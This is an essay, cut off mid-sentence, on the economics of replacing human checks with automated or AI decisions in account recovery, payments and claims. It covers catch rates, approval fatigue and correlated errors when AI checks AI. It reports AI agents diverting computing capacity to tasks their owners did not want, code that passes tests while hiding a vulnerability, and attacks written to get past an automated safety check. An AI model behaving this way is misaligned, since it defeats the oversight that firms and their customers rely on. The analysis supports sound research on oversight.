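# Cost pressure and the removal of human judgment from high-stakes decisions

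## What a human check is and what replacing it means

Banks, insurers, online services and public agencies routinely move money, hand over control of accounts, refuse claims and erase records, and people get hurt when these actions go wrong. In many of these organisations, a member of staff has to approve the action first. This is a human check, a point at which a person can stop or change an action before it takes effect. Firms and public bodies are now taking people out of these steps and letting software act alone. This is attractive because staff cost money and take time, and most of the requests they review are legitimate. But a few bad requests can do a lot of damage, often to someone other than the organisation that saved the money.

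When a customer loses her phone, forgets her password and asks for a reset, the organisation has to establish that she owns the account. She may have a recovery code, which the US standards agency NIST defines as a secret that a service gives its subscriber for this situation. If she has lost that too, a person or software has to judge her claim.

Where a person checks identity before a password reset, the account holder calls a help desk. The rules that Clorox, the cleaning-products company, gave its help desk in January 2023 are a fair example, though they covered employees' accounts, not customers'. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the help-desk worker had to direct callers to a tool that verified their identity and let them reset the password themselves. If the tool was down, the worker had to ask for the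 caller's username and manager's name. The worker also had to email the employee and the manager about any reset, so the employee would find out if someone else had called.

Dayos, a business-software company in Singapore, handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries at its internal IT desk without a staff member checking each one. These make up 60% of its tickets. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes the process. Software reads the request and proposes a fix, the requester confirms or disputes it, and the software closes the ticket. A reviewer reads a cross-section of these tickets every two weeks. Dayos saves $121,000 a year on licences for its old ticketing system. The requester's confirmation helps when the software has misunderstood the problem, but an impostor would also confirm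 the fix, so stopping one depends on whatever identity test the software applies.

Both people and software can fail to verify someone's identity before resetting a password. Clorox alleges that workers at Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, repeatedly reset credentials in August 2023 for a caller who never proved his identity. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Meta's AI support assistant reset Instagram passwords for the wrong people in 2026.

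A check can also block a legitimate action, and firms find this mistake easier to overlook. IDPro, a professional association for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost her password, backup codes and login devices loses the account without recourse. Someone who can't get back in may simply give up, whereas a stolen account tends to produce a furious customer and a fraud report. Every check lets some bad actions through and blocks some good ones. A stricter rule usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, and only better information about the case reduces both. When the action being checked is the refusal of a medical claim, letting a bad action through means wrongly refusing a claim, and blocking a good one means the insurer pays a bill it did not owe.

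### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes three positions. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the totals. Approving each action gives the most control but is the slowest, and when volume is heavy, people begin approving actions without really checking them. People on the loop lose vigilance, and people over the loop learn late about harm to any one customer because they see only totals.

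Organisations use "human in the loop" loosely, so it is worth checking what they mean when they promise it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the phrase to systems in which software makes most routine decisions and people handle the exceptions, an arrangement that the definitions above class as on the loop. Baum and Laux, whose account *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, see the two roles as different in kind. The person in the loop is part of the process that produces the result, while the person on the loop stands outside it and can correct it. On this view, an approver who waves everything through provides no oversight at all. That seems slightly too strong, because even a bored approver stops the occasional glaring case, though how many would need to be measured.

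Firms seldom remove a check in one go. The usual order has four stages.

| Stage | What a person sees | When | Who notices a mistake in the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | All requests | Before the action | There are no other cases |
| Flagged cases | Requests that the software marks as doubtful | Before the action | Usually the person harmed |
| Samples | A selection of finished cases | After the action | Usually the person harmed |
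| Complaints only | Cases that somebody disputes | After the action | Nobody, unless the person harmed speaks up |

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a consultant on underwater vehicles described this path. He wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Across the paper's eighteen interviews with senior practitioners, keeping people in the loop was the current default, and many interviewees expected a move to on the loop. The interviews concerned software engineering, so they are only loose evidence about claims offices and help desks. An organisation can be at several stages at once. At Dayos, an engineer must approve every fix in a middle tier that makes up 30% of tickets, and the software does not work on the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

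The largest step in the table is from reviewing flagged cases to reviewing samples. An audit of finished cases is no longer a human check, because the action has already taken effect. It can reveal a faulty rule and so protect later customers, but it is poor at finding rare errors. If one reset in a thousand goes to an impostor and the auditor reads a hundred resets, the chance that the sample contains even one bad reset is about 10%. Once only complaints remain, errors are detected only by the people harmed, and an error they cannot see or do not know how to dispute goes uncorrected.

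### Stakes and reversibility

IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes actions and irreversible actions, which it lists separately. Its high-stakes examples include editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, and anything that may trigger liability. Its irreversible examples are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. The stakes of an action depend on how much harm it does if it is wrong, and the action is reversible to the extent that someone can undo that harm later. For example, an email sent to the wrong customer cannot be recalled but usually does little harm.

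For economic purposes, an action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its harm, or if undoing it would cost about as much as the harm itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on software agents, uses nearly the same definition, covering actions for which compensation is either impossible or prohibitively costly.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. If any condition fails, the best anyone can do is compensate, and serious harm may come first. The conditions were written for software tools, but they also apply well to ordinary business.

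A bank transfer, for example, meets the first condition because the bank has a perfect record of yesterday's balances. It generally fails the other two because the money is now at another bank and the recipient may have moved it on. The sending bank can still refund its customer, but this costs the bank as much as the customer lost, so the transfer counts as irreversible even when the victim gets all the money back.

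In account recovery, resetting a password again doesn't undo what an intruder did after the first reset. Dayos rates password resets "fully reversible", but that is true only of the password itself. Clorox says the attackers used their first credentials to gather information, then obtained those of an IT security employee with privileged access. It says it discovered the intrusion after three hours and still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging reversibility by an action's consequences rather than by whether the command can be reversed. By that standard, the Dayos rating is too generous for any account an attacker would want to steal.

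An insurer that has wrongly refused a medical claim can easily reverse the refusal and pay. This repairs most of the harm if the patient paid for her treatment and waited two months for the money, but it may repair very little if she put the treatment off, because the delay itself does the damage. As Darapaneni and colleagues describe it, Canada's federal directive on automated decisions allows for this by having officials score a system on how long its effects last, how vulnerable the affected people are and what recourse they have, as well as on how reversible the effects are.

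The harm from deleting a database depends almost entirely on the backup. If there is a recent copy and staff who can restore it, what would have been a disaster takes only an afternoon to fix. But in tests on files and small databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring an old snapshot could erase work other people had done since.

A firm can therefore make some actions easier to reverse. Backups, cancellation windows and a day's delay on unusual payments all reduce the harm from a wrong action, and so reduce the value of having a person check it first. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more independent review it warrants beforehand. The weak point is rating how reversible an action is. When Sufi, with AI assistance, reviewed 148 entries in the pair's own draft catalogue of software tools, he agreed with the draft rating for 75 and rated 67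 as harder to undo than the draft had. A firm that wants to automate a step has an incentive to settle such doubts by rating the action reversible.

### From advice to action

Automated decisions and software agents that follow fixed rules are much older than the current wave of AI. Since 2025, it has become common for products built on language models to carry out tasks as well as give advice. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts the question-and-answer chatbots of a couple of years earlier with models that run code, manage files and complete work across several applications. In a business, that work can include updating a customer record or making a payment.

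Darapaneni and colleagues separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A credit model that scores an applicant only predicts, while an agent that declines the application and writes the refusal into the file carries the process through to execution. The distinction matters because advice came with a built-in human check. If a chatbot recommended a refund, an employee still had to issue it and could decline to. Once software can act on its own, a check exists only where someone has designed one and keeps paying for it. Checking is also harder to do well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

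The best usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This looks more like a move from in the loop to on the loop than like people ceasing to care, though the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stopped the right actions. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, 73% of agent actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is somewhat reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample of about a million actions is still about 8,000. Anthropic's own model also classified the actions, and nearly half of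 them were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. The data end in early 2026.

### Who gains and who loses

The deciding firm is the organisation, private or public, that chooses whether to keep the check. It saves wages and time by removing the check. Its software vendor earns fees, and their contract determines how much of any loss the vendor bears. Workers may lose their jobs, or keep them and see only the hard cases. Customers get faster answers and perhaps lower prices, but some are wrongly refused or have their accounts stolen. Third parties can be harmed even though they have no dealings with the firm. Attackers, unlike the other groups, adapt. Ordinary errors occur at random, but a fraudster who finds a request that works will repeat it until someone notices.

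The Clorox case had nearly all of these parties, with a labour contractor in the vendor's place. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million and wants Cognizant to pay. Insurers have already covered $100 million. Clorox could not process orders fast enough, and its products became scarce in shops. This also hurt retailers and shoppers, who had no say in how the help desk verified callers.

Economists use the term "externality" for harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who made it. When the decision is about how much to spend on security, the harm is a security externality. A firm can cause this harm without malice or even carelessness. When it weighs a reviewer's wages against the losses the reviewer prevents, it will naturally count only its own losses. If those are a small part of the total, it can drop a check that was well worth its cost to everyone taken together.

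Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A company with generous cyber insurance may spend less on verifying callers, and a bank customer who expects a refund may check less carefully whom she is paying. Nothing in the reported facts suggests that insurance made Clorox careless. Reducing either moral hazard or the externality can worsen the other. Making a bank refund defrauded customers shrinks the externality, because the loss moves to the party that chose the level of checking, but it also gives those customers less reason to be careful.

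## When a human check pays for itself

A firm deciding whether to keep a reviewer compares the cost of each review with the losses it saves the firm. The comparison depends on seven quantities, shown below with invented values for a service that moves customers' money on request.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a request is wrong | 0.2% |
| d | Catch rate: share of wrong requests the reviewer stops | 60% |
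| L | Total harm from one wrong request | $4,000 |
| b | Loss share: part of that harm the firm pays for | 10% |
| c | Cost of one review, including the delay | $3 |
| f | Share of good requests the reviewer wrongly blocks | 0 |
| g | Cost of each wrongful block | Irrelevant while f is 0 |

One request in 500 is wrong and does $4,000 of harm, so an unreviewed request does $8 of harm on average. A reviewer who stops 60% of the wrong ones prevents $4.80 of that. The firm pays for only a tenth of the harm, which makes its own saving 48 cents, and the review costs $3. The firm drops the reviewer. In general, it reviews when

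p × d × b × L > c + (1 − p) × f × g

The left side is the loss the firm avoids, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the cost of good requests the reviewer blocks by mistake. The same rule works for society as a whole if b is set to 1 and g also includes what a wrongful block costs the customer. By that rule, the review is worth $1.80 more than it costs. The firm would reach the same conclusion only if b, its share of the loss, were above 62.5% ($3 / $4.80). A law that makes firms repay victims raises b towards that point.

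Some reviews also cost society more than they save. This one would if better software brought the error rate below 0.125%, or if hurried reviewers caught fewer than 37.5% of the wrong requests. It also would if the reviewer turned away 2% of good requests at a cost of $100 each, which would raise the cost per request from $3 to about $5. Much of that $100 may be the customer's lost time, which costs the firm nothing. So a firm that must refund every theft but loses little by turning people away may keep checks that do more harm than good, while a firm that pays for few of its mistakes will tend to drop useful ones.

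A firm partly chooses its catch rate. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a theoretical paper from 2026, checking gets more expensive as it gets more thorough, because a first look finds the obvious errors and finding the rest takes recomputation, outside sources or an expert. Suppose a ten-second look costs 10 cents and catches 20% of wrong requests. That saves the firm 16 cents, so the firm will pay for it. Going on to the full review costs another $2.90 and prevents another $3.20 of harm, but only 32 cents of that harm would fall on the firm. A firm with a small loss share may therefore keep a person at the screen but pay for only ten seconds of attention, and it can still truthfully report that a person approves every request.

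### When attackers respond

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but fraudsters look for firms that have stopped checking. Suppose they send enough extra requests after the reviewer has gone to raise p to 1%. Reviews would then prevent $24 of harm per request. The firm's share of that would be $2.40, still less than the $3 cost of a review, so the firm would not bring the reviewer back until p passed 1.25%.

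These figures count only the fraud a reviewer would catch. If bringing back the reviewer would also drive attackers away, the check is worth more, even to the firm. Without a reviewer, the firm loses $4 per request. With a reviewer and p back at 0.2%, it loses 32 cents and spends $3, which leaves it 68 cents better off. But a firm that judges its reviewers by the fraud they caught last year would have seen a saving of only 48 cents per request and let them go, because deterred fraud doesn't appear in its records. The gain to society is harder to estimate, because if the fraudsters move to another firm with no reviewer, that firm's losses offset part of the first firm's gain.

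### Mistakes nobody can undo

The formula also assumes that the firm must either act now or refuse. Often it can wait, and waiting is especially valuable when the action is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness that could not be restored afterward. If the next few years may show how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value because it can still be developed later. This holds even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

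Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examined how the two relate. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning once one has decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of waiting.

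In the payment example, suppose the bank holds each payment for 24 hours and sends a message to the contact details it had before the request, and half of the victims see the message and object. The quasi-option value, which is the value of what the bank learns by waiting, is then $4 per payment, half of the $8 expected harm. If the hold costs the bank 10 cents and its customers $1 in inconvenience on average, the net value of waiting is $2.90.

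If the bank could recall any payment for free, it could pay at once and correct mistakes later. A hold is also pointless if nobody learns anything during it. Delaying a payment without telling the account holder or looking into the recipient probably only annoys the customer.

A firm can replace a human check with software in a day, but it can't quickly rehire people who can recognize a bad request. If it is unsure of its error rate, it has good reason to automate a tenth of its requests first and keep the team together until it knows.

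### One error, many cases

Two systems can have the same average error rate and very different risks. Suppose the staff of a service that gets 100,000 requests a year wrongly approve about 200 of them, each for a different reason. This does about $800,000 of harm every year. Now suppose software makes no mistakes in 49 years out of 50, but in the remaining year a fault makes it wrongly approve a tenth of all requests. Its average error rate is also 0.2%, but the errors in the bad year do $40 million of harm.

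The formula gives the same answer for both because it uses averages. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If this one has $5 million, the victims bear the other $35 million, even if the law makes the firm liable for everything. Its expected payment is $100,000 a year against expected harm of $800,000, so its real loss share is 12.5%.

A fault in software that many firms use can hit all of them at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a theoretical paper from the Bank for International Settlements, includes such "common losses" and cites the security company CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024. Researchers detected network disruptions immediately after the update at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied. No AI was making decisions there, but the example shows how many organizations one error can affect.

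Separate AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Between human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate CVs, then simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates the shared error.

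Repeated errors are easier to spot than scattered ones, a single correction stops them, and the software's log can show whom they affected. Two hundred unrelated human mistakes have to be discovered separately. People can also repeat an error, if their training manual is wrong. I think the risk of repetition is less a reason to have someone read every case than to find faults quickly and limit how many irreversible actions software can take before anyone looks.

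### Cheaper substitutes for a reviewer

A firm can protect its customers in other ways. The table compares several of them in the same example, with p at 0.2% and b at 10%. Each gain is per request, after costs, compared with no protection. The costs and effects are again invented.

| Measure | Assumed cost and effect | Net gain to society | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews every request | $3; stops 60% of wrong requests | $1.80 | −$2.52 |
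| Person reviews the riskiest tenth | $3 per review; the tenth contains 80% of wrong requests | $3.54 | $0.08 |
| 24-hour hold with a message | 10 cents to the firm, $1 to customers; half of victims object | $2.90 | $0.30 |
| $1,000 cap | Thieves take $1,000 instead of $4,000; 5% of customers need more and see a reviewer at $3 | $5.85 | $0.45 |
| A way to reverse the action | 50 cents; recovers 70% of the harm | $5.10 | $0.06 |
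| Random sample of a tenth, afterwards | $3 per review; stops nothing directly | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Second automated check with different blind spots | 5 cents; stops 60% | $4.75 | $0.43 |
| Second automated check with shared blind spots | 5 cents; stops 15% | $1.15 | $0.07 |

Most of these measures pay for themselves even though the firm bears only a tenth of the harm. A firm with a small share of the loss is therefore more likely to give customers cheap protection than none, and the danger is in cases where cheap protection doesn't work. The gains from these measures can't be added together, because each measure leaves less harm for the others to prevent. Once the firm can recover 70% of the harm, for example, only $2.40 of the original $8 is left, and a full review would cost $3 to prevent $1.44 of it.

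Reviewing only the riskiest tenth of requests does better than reviewing everything because the reviewer's time goes to requests where p is high, 1.6% in this example. This approach depends on a risk score that works. Among the 90% of requests that nobody reviews, about one in 2,250 is still wrong.

A hold is better than a human reviewer when the victim would recognise the mistake and the reviewer would not, as when a request looks plausible but the account holder never made it. It is worse when the delay itself does damage, as with medical treatment or wages. It also does little for someone a fraudster has tricked into sending the payment herself, unless she has second thoughts overnight. Since customers bear $1 of the $1.10 that a hold costs, a firm may use holds too freely.

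Caps on transfers reduce the harm even from mistakes that nobody detects, which a reviewer cannot do. They also limit the damage from a repeated software fault. But the cap has to apply to the total over a period, or a thief can get around a $1,000 limit by making four transfers and taking $4,000. A cap on money also doesn't help when the thief is after something without a dollar amount, such as control of an email account.

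Reversal works best when mistakes are found quickly and the harm is mostly financial. A refund that the firm funds itself does not count as reversal, because it raises b without changing L.

Randomly sampling finished cases can reveal widespread faults, but the table shows only its cost because it stops no individual error. Suppose the service handles 1,000 requests a day and an update causes the software to approve 5% of them wrongly, at a cost of $200,000 a day. Reading 100 finished cases costs $300 and, with a 60% catch rate, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors on the first day. Sampling also gives the firm a continuing estimate of p, which it needs for these calculations and would otherwise lose when it removed its reviewers. Reviewing a random tenth *before* the action takes effect would cost an average of 30 cents per request and prevent 48 cents of harm, the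 same ratio as a full review, though it might also deter some attackers.

A second automated check at 5 cents needs to stop only about 23% of wrong requests to be worth more to society than the $3 reviewer who stops 60%. The relevant rate is the share it stops of the requests that the first system wrongly approved, so a firm that tests it on a general collection of bad requests will get too favourable a result. A different kind of check, such as comparing the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, seems more likely than a second language model to catch what the first one missed.

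A person has the clearest advantage over an automated system when the harm is large and permanent, no monetary limit caps it, the victim won't hear about it in time to act, and someone has to look for the evidence, perhaps by making a phone call. Some account recoveries meet all these conditions, as do some refusals of urgent medical treatment.

### Verification as the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper from February, ask what happens across the economy when firms make this kind of calculation while AI keeps getting cheaper. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify, meaning to establish that the result is right, is

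checker's wage × time until a mistake comes to light ÷ checker's experience

Software tools detect some programming errors within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that a venture-capital investment was bad. In the model, a longer wait raises the cost because somebody has to answer for the result in the meantime.

A firm automates a task when software costs less than a worker's wage. It verifies the result when this costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. The two comparisons divide work into four zones:

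- In the *safe industrial zone*, software does the work cheaply and people can afford to check it.
- In the *runaway risk zone*, the work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.
- In the *artisan zone*, people still do the work more cheaply than software, and checking it is affordable.
- In the *pure tacit zone*, the work is expensive both to automate and to check.

A routine password reset is probably in the safe zone. A benefit refusal is closer to the runaway risk zone if no one discovers an error until the claimant wins an appeal a year later.

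Firms deploy software in the runaway risk zone because it is profitable. In the model, each firm chooses the verification budget that minimises its spending on verification plus what it expects to pay for failures. The expected payment depends on how much of the damage courts, insurers and customers make the firm bear, which plays the same part as b. As with the $3 reviewer, but on a larger scale, when that amount approaches zero the budget falls to the lowest feasible level and the firm still saves the wages.

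The resulting externality is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N

Here τ (tau) measures alignment, or how closely the software does what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. N is the amount of work the software does, and s is the share of that work people can afford to verify. If the software does 100,000 tasks with a τ of 0.99, and people can afford to verify 60% of them, X is 400 tasks. Catalini and colleagues call X a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks like good work. One of their examples is code that passes every functional test but contains a hidden vulnerability.

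The paper predicts that s will shrink over time. People learn to check work by first doing the routine version of it, and automation removes the junior jobs where they do this. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The remaining experts' corrections also help train the software to replace them.

The paper presents a theory and estimates none of its curves from data. It takes wages and verification budgets as given in the core model, and only sketches the argument about competitive markets. It therefore can't show how much work is in the runaway risk zone today. Its formula for X also treats verified work as harmless, as if checkers caught every mistake. The link it draws between the cost of checking and the time until a mistake comes to light suits venture capital much better than a help desk, where a worker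 can verify a caller in five minutes whether a theft would be discovered tomorrow or next year.

The most important assumption is that human time will continue to limit verification. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology", but the paper itself allows that better tools can increase what an expert checks in an hour. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. If checking is expensive only because nobody has invested in the tools, the problem should ease as the tools improve. If checking is difficult because it requires clinical, legal, audit or fiduciary judgment, the problem should persist. Many checks on payments and password resets look like the first kind, and decisions about medical treatment look like the second. Wherever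 automated verification becomes cheap and reliable, work moves from the runaway risk zone to the safe one, and the externality shrinks without any change in the law.

The obvious way to make verification cheaper is to have AI check AI, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this because its cost falls with the cost of computing. They distrust it because a checker whose design and training data resemble those of the AI it checks is likely to accept the same plausible falsehoods. The firm would then record more of its work as verified while the quality of that work declined. In their equations, AI checking multiplies the speed at which software drifts from people's intentions by a number much greater than 1, which they assume rather than measure.

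Other research broadly supports this argument. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrated weaker models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Looking inside the checking model may not help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models judge the same claims and found that errors read from their internal states were at least as correlated as errors in their answers, and harder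 to detect.

None of these studies measured how many wrongful payments or refusals a second model would stop. Their results are far from showing that the second check is worthless, since in the payment example it was worth its 5 cents even when it stopped only 15% of wrong requests. The results are a better argument for keeping the human reviewer even when two models agree.

Pinter challenges the broader claim that markets buy too little verification. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks their owners did not want, and owners can pay for verification that reduces this. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. Owners buy slightly too much verification if there is no risk of a common loss, but may buy too much or too little if there is. These owners bear the cost of the wasted capacity themselves,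 so the finding offers little reassurance to a bank customer who bears the cost of the bank's mistakes. Even in this model, people would be better off if firms together shifted a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

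## What reviewers catch, and how time pressure weakens them

The case for the reviewer in the payment example depends on the 60% catch rate, which was invented. Below 37.5%, the $3 review would cost more than the harm it prevented. Banks, insurers and help desks seldom publish how many wrong actions their staff stop. Most recent measurements come from people supervising coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), because researchers can plant an error there and see who notices. Approving a command differs from approving a payment, so these measurements are only a rough guide to payment review.

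### Where software does better alone

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked them to approve its commands, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one request with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

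Adding a person to that check would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the software let through. If their refusals had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16, so some commands seem to be hard for both people and software to catch. In the payment example, where an unchecked request does $8 of harm on average, software this good would prevent $7.12 of it. A person who then looked at every request, and did as well as the testers, would prevent another 4.6 cents, but even a five-second look costs 5 cents at the earlier rate of a cent a second.

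This is good evidence for taking people out of routine approvals. Anthropic acted on it by making the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

The gap is probably smaller when people have something to lose. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a buyer would also need to know how many harmless commands the software blocks.

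Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged. It rated 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, a safety company, also wrote attacks designed to get past the automated check, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

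A reviewer can even make decisions worse by rejecting good requests. Suppose tired reviewers approve most of the bad requests and wrongly reject a few good ones, so that 0.2% of the final decisions are wrong, the same share as without review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) values review by comparing the error rates before and after it. Under that rule, this review is worth nothing, even before subtracting the reviewers' pay.

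People add most where more software doesn't help. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) tested two AI models on labelling work for online shops. At least one model was right on 79.1% of items, so choosing between their answers could not give higher accuracy than that. The system marked 305 of the 1,405 items as ambiguous, and neither model was right on about half of those. The model that reasoned at greater length did worse on the ambiguous items than the one that answered directly. Policies that sent hard items to people achieved more than 79.1% accuracy. However, the correct answers in labelling work usually come from human judgement, which favours human reviewers in this comparison.

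Agents also overlook evidence of their own mistakes. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model review the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves. The researchers think an independent judge could have caught many of the errors by reading the unused evidence, and that judge could be a person or another program.

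### How attention fades

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets. Yet the operator must take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. If a help desk automated ordinary password resets, its staff would see only the strange cases, and after a year or two they might no longer know what an ordinary one looks like.

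Even a skilled person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. In 2023 Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied failed agents, published a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with and without AI help. They attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help to automation bias. This figure is a share of errors, not the rate at which clinicians accepted wrong suggestions, and it doesn't show that the help did harm overall. If AI cut a clinician's errors from ten to four, her patients would be better off even if two of the four came from trusting it too much.

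Approval fatigue is the loss of attention in people who have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users can avoid approval requests by confining the agent to a sealed-off environment, which takes work to set up, or by switching the requests off, which is unsafe in most situations. By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

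Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, and even an alert user would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often and set out what the agent intends to do, so users have something to judge. Firms may get more useful human decisions by asking for fewer, larger ones.

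### Checking hard and still missing the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people miss errors, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was right, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden mistake. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes (39%).

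One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this error. A reviewer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should bring the balance to zero, but would have to think of that test.

Few of the misses came from a failure to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. Participants produced evidence of the mistake in 35 cases and recognised it in 30, misreading the evidence in the other five. A firm that counts how often its reviewers open a file or run a test would have rated nearly all of this work as diligent.

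Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find the cases that need a second look. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the mistake, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped participants find the mistakes they missed.

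A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, it is a problem for payment reviewers, who in the running example see 499 good requests for every bad one.

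The study also gives a reason to worry about skill loss. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If knowing the underlying work helps reviewers catch mistakes, a reviewer who stops doing that work may slowly get worse at checking it. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the main study, one said her coding skills were "getting rusty". The researchers did not follow anyone long enough to measure such a decline.

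### How much review a target needs

A firm that reviews only doubtful cases needs software that can tell which cases are doubtful. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured what this does to the amount of human work. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the system reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence. The firm accepts answers above a chosen confidence level and sends the rest to a clinician. Its overall reliability is then

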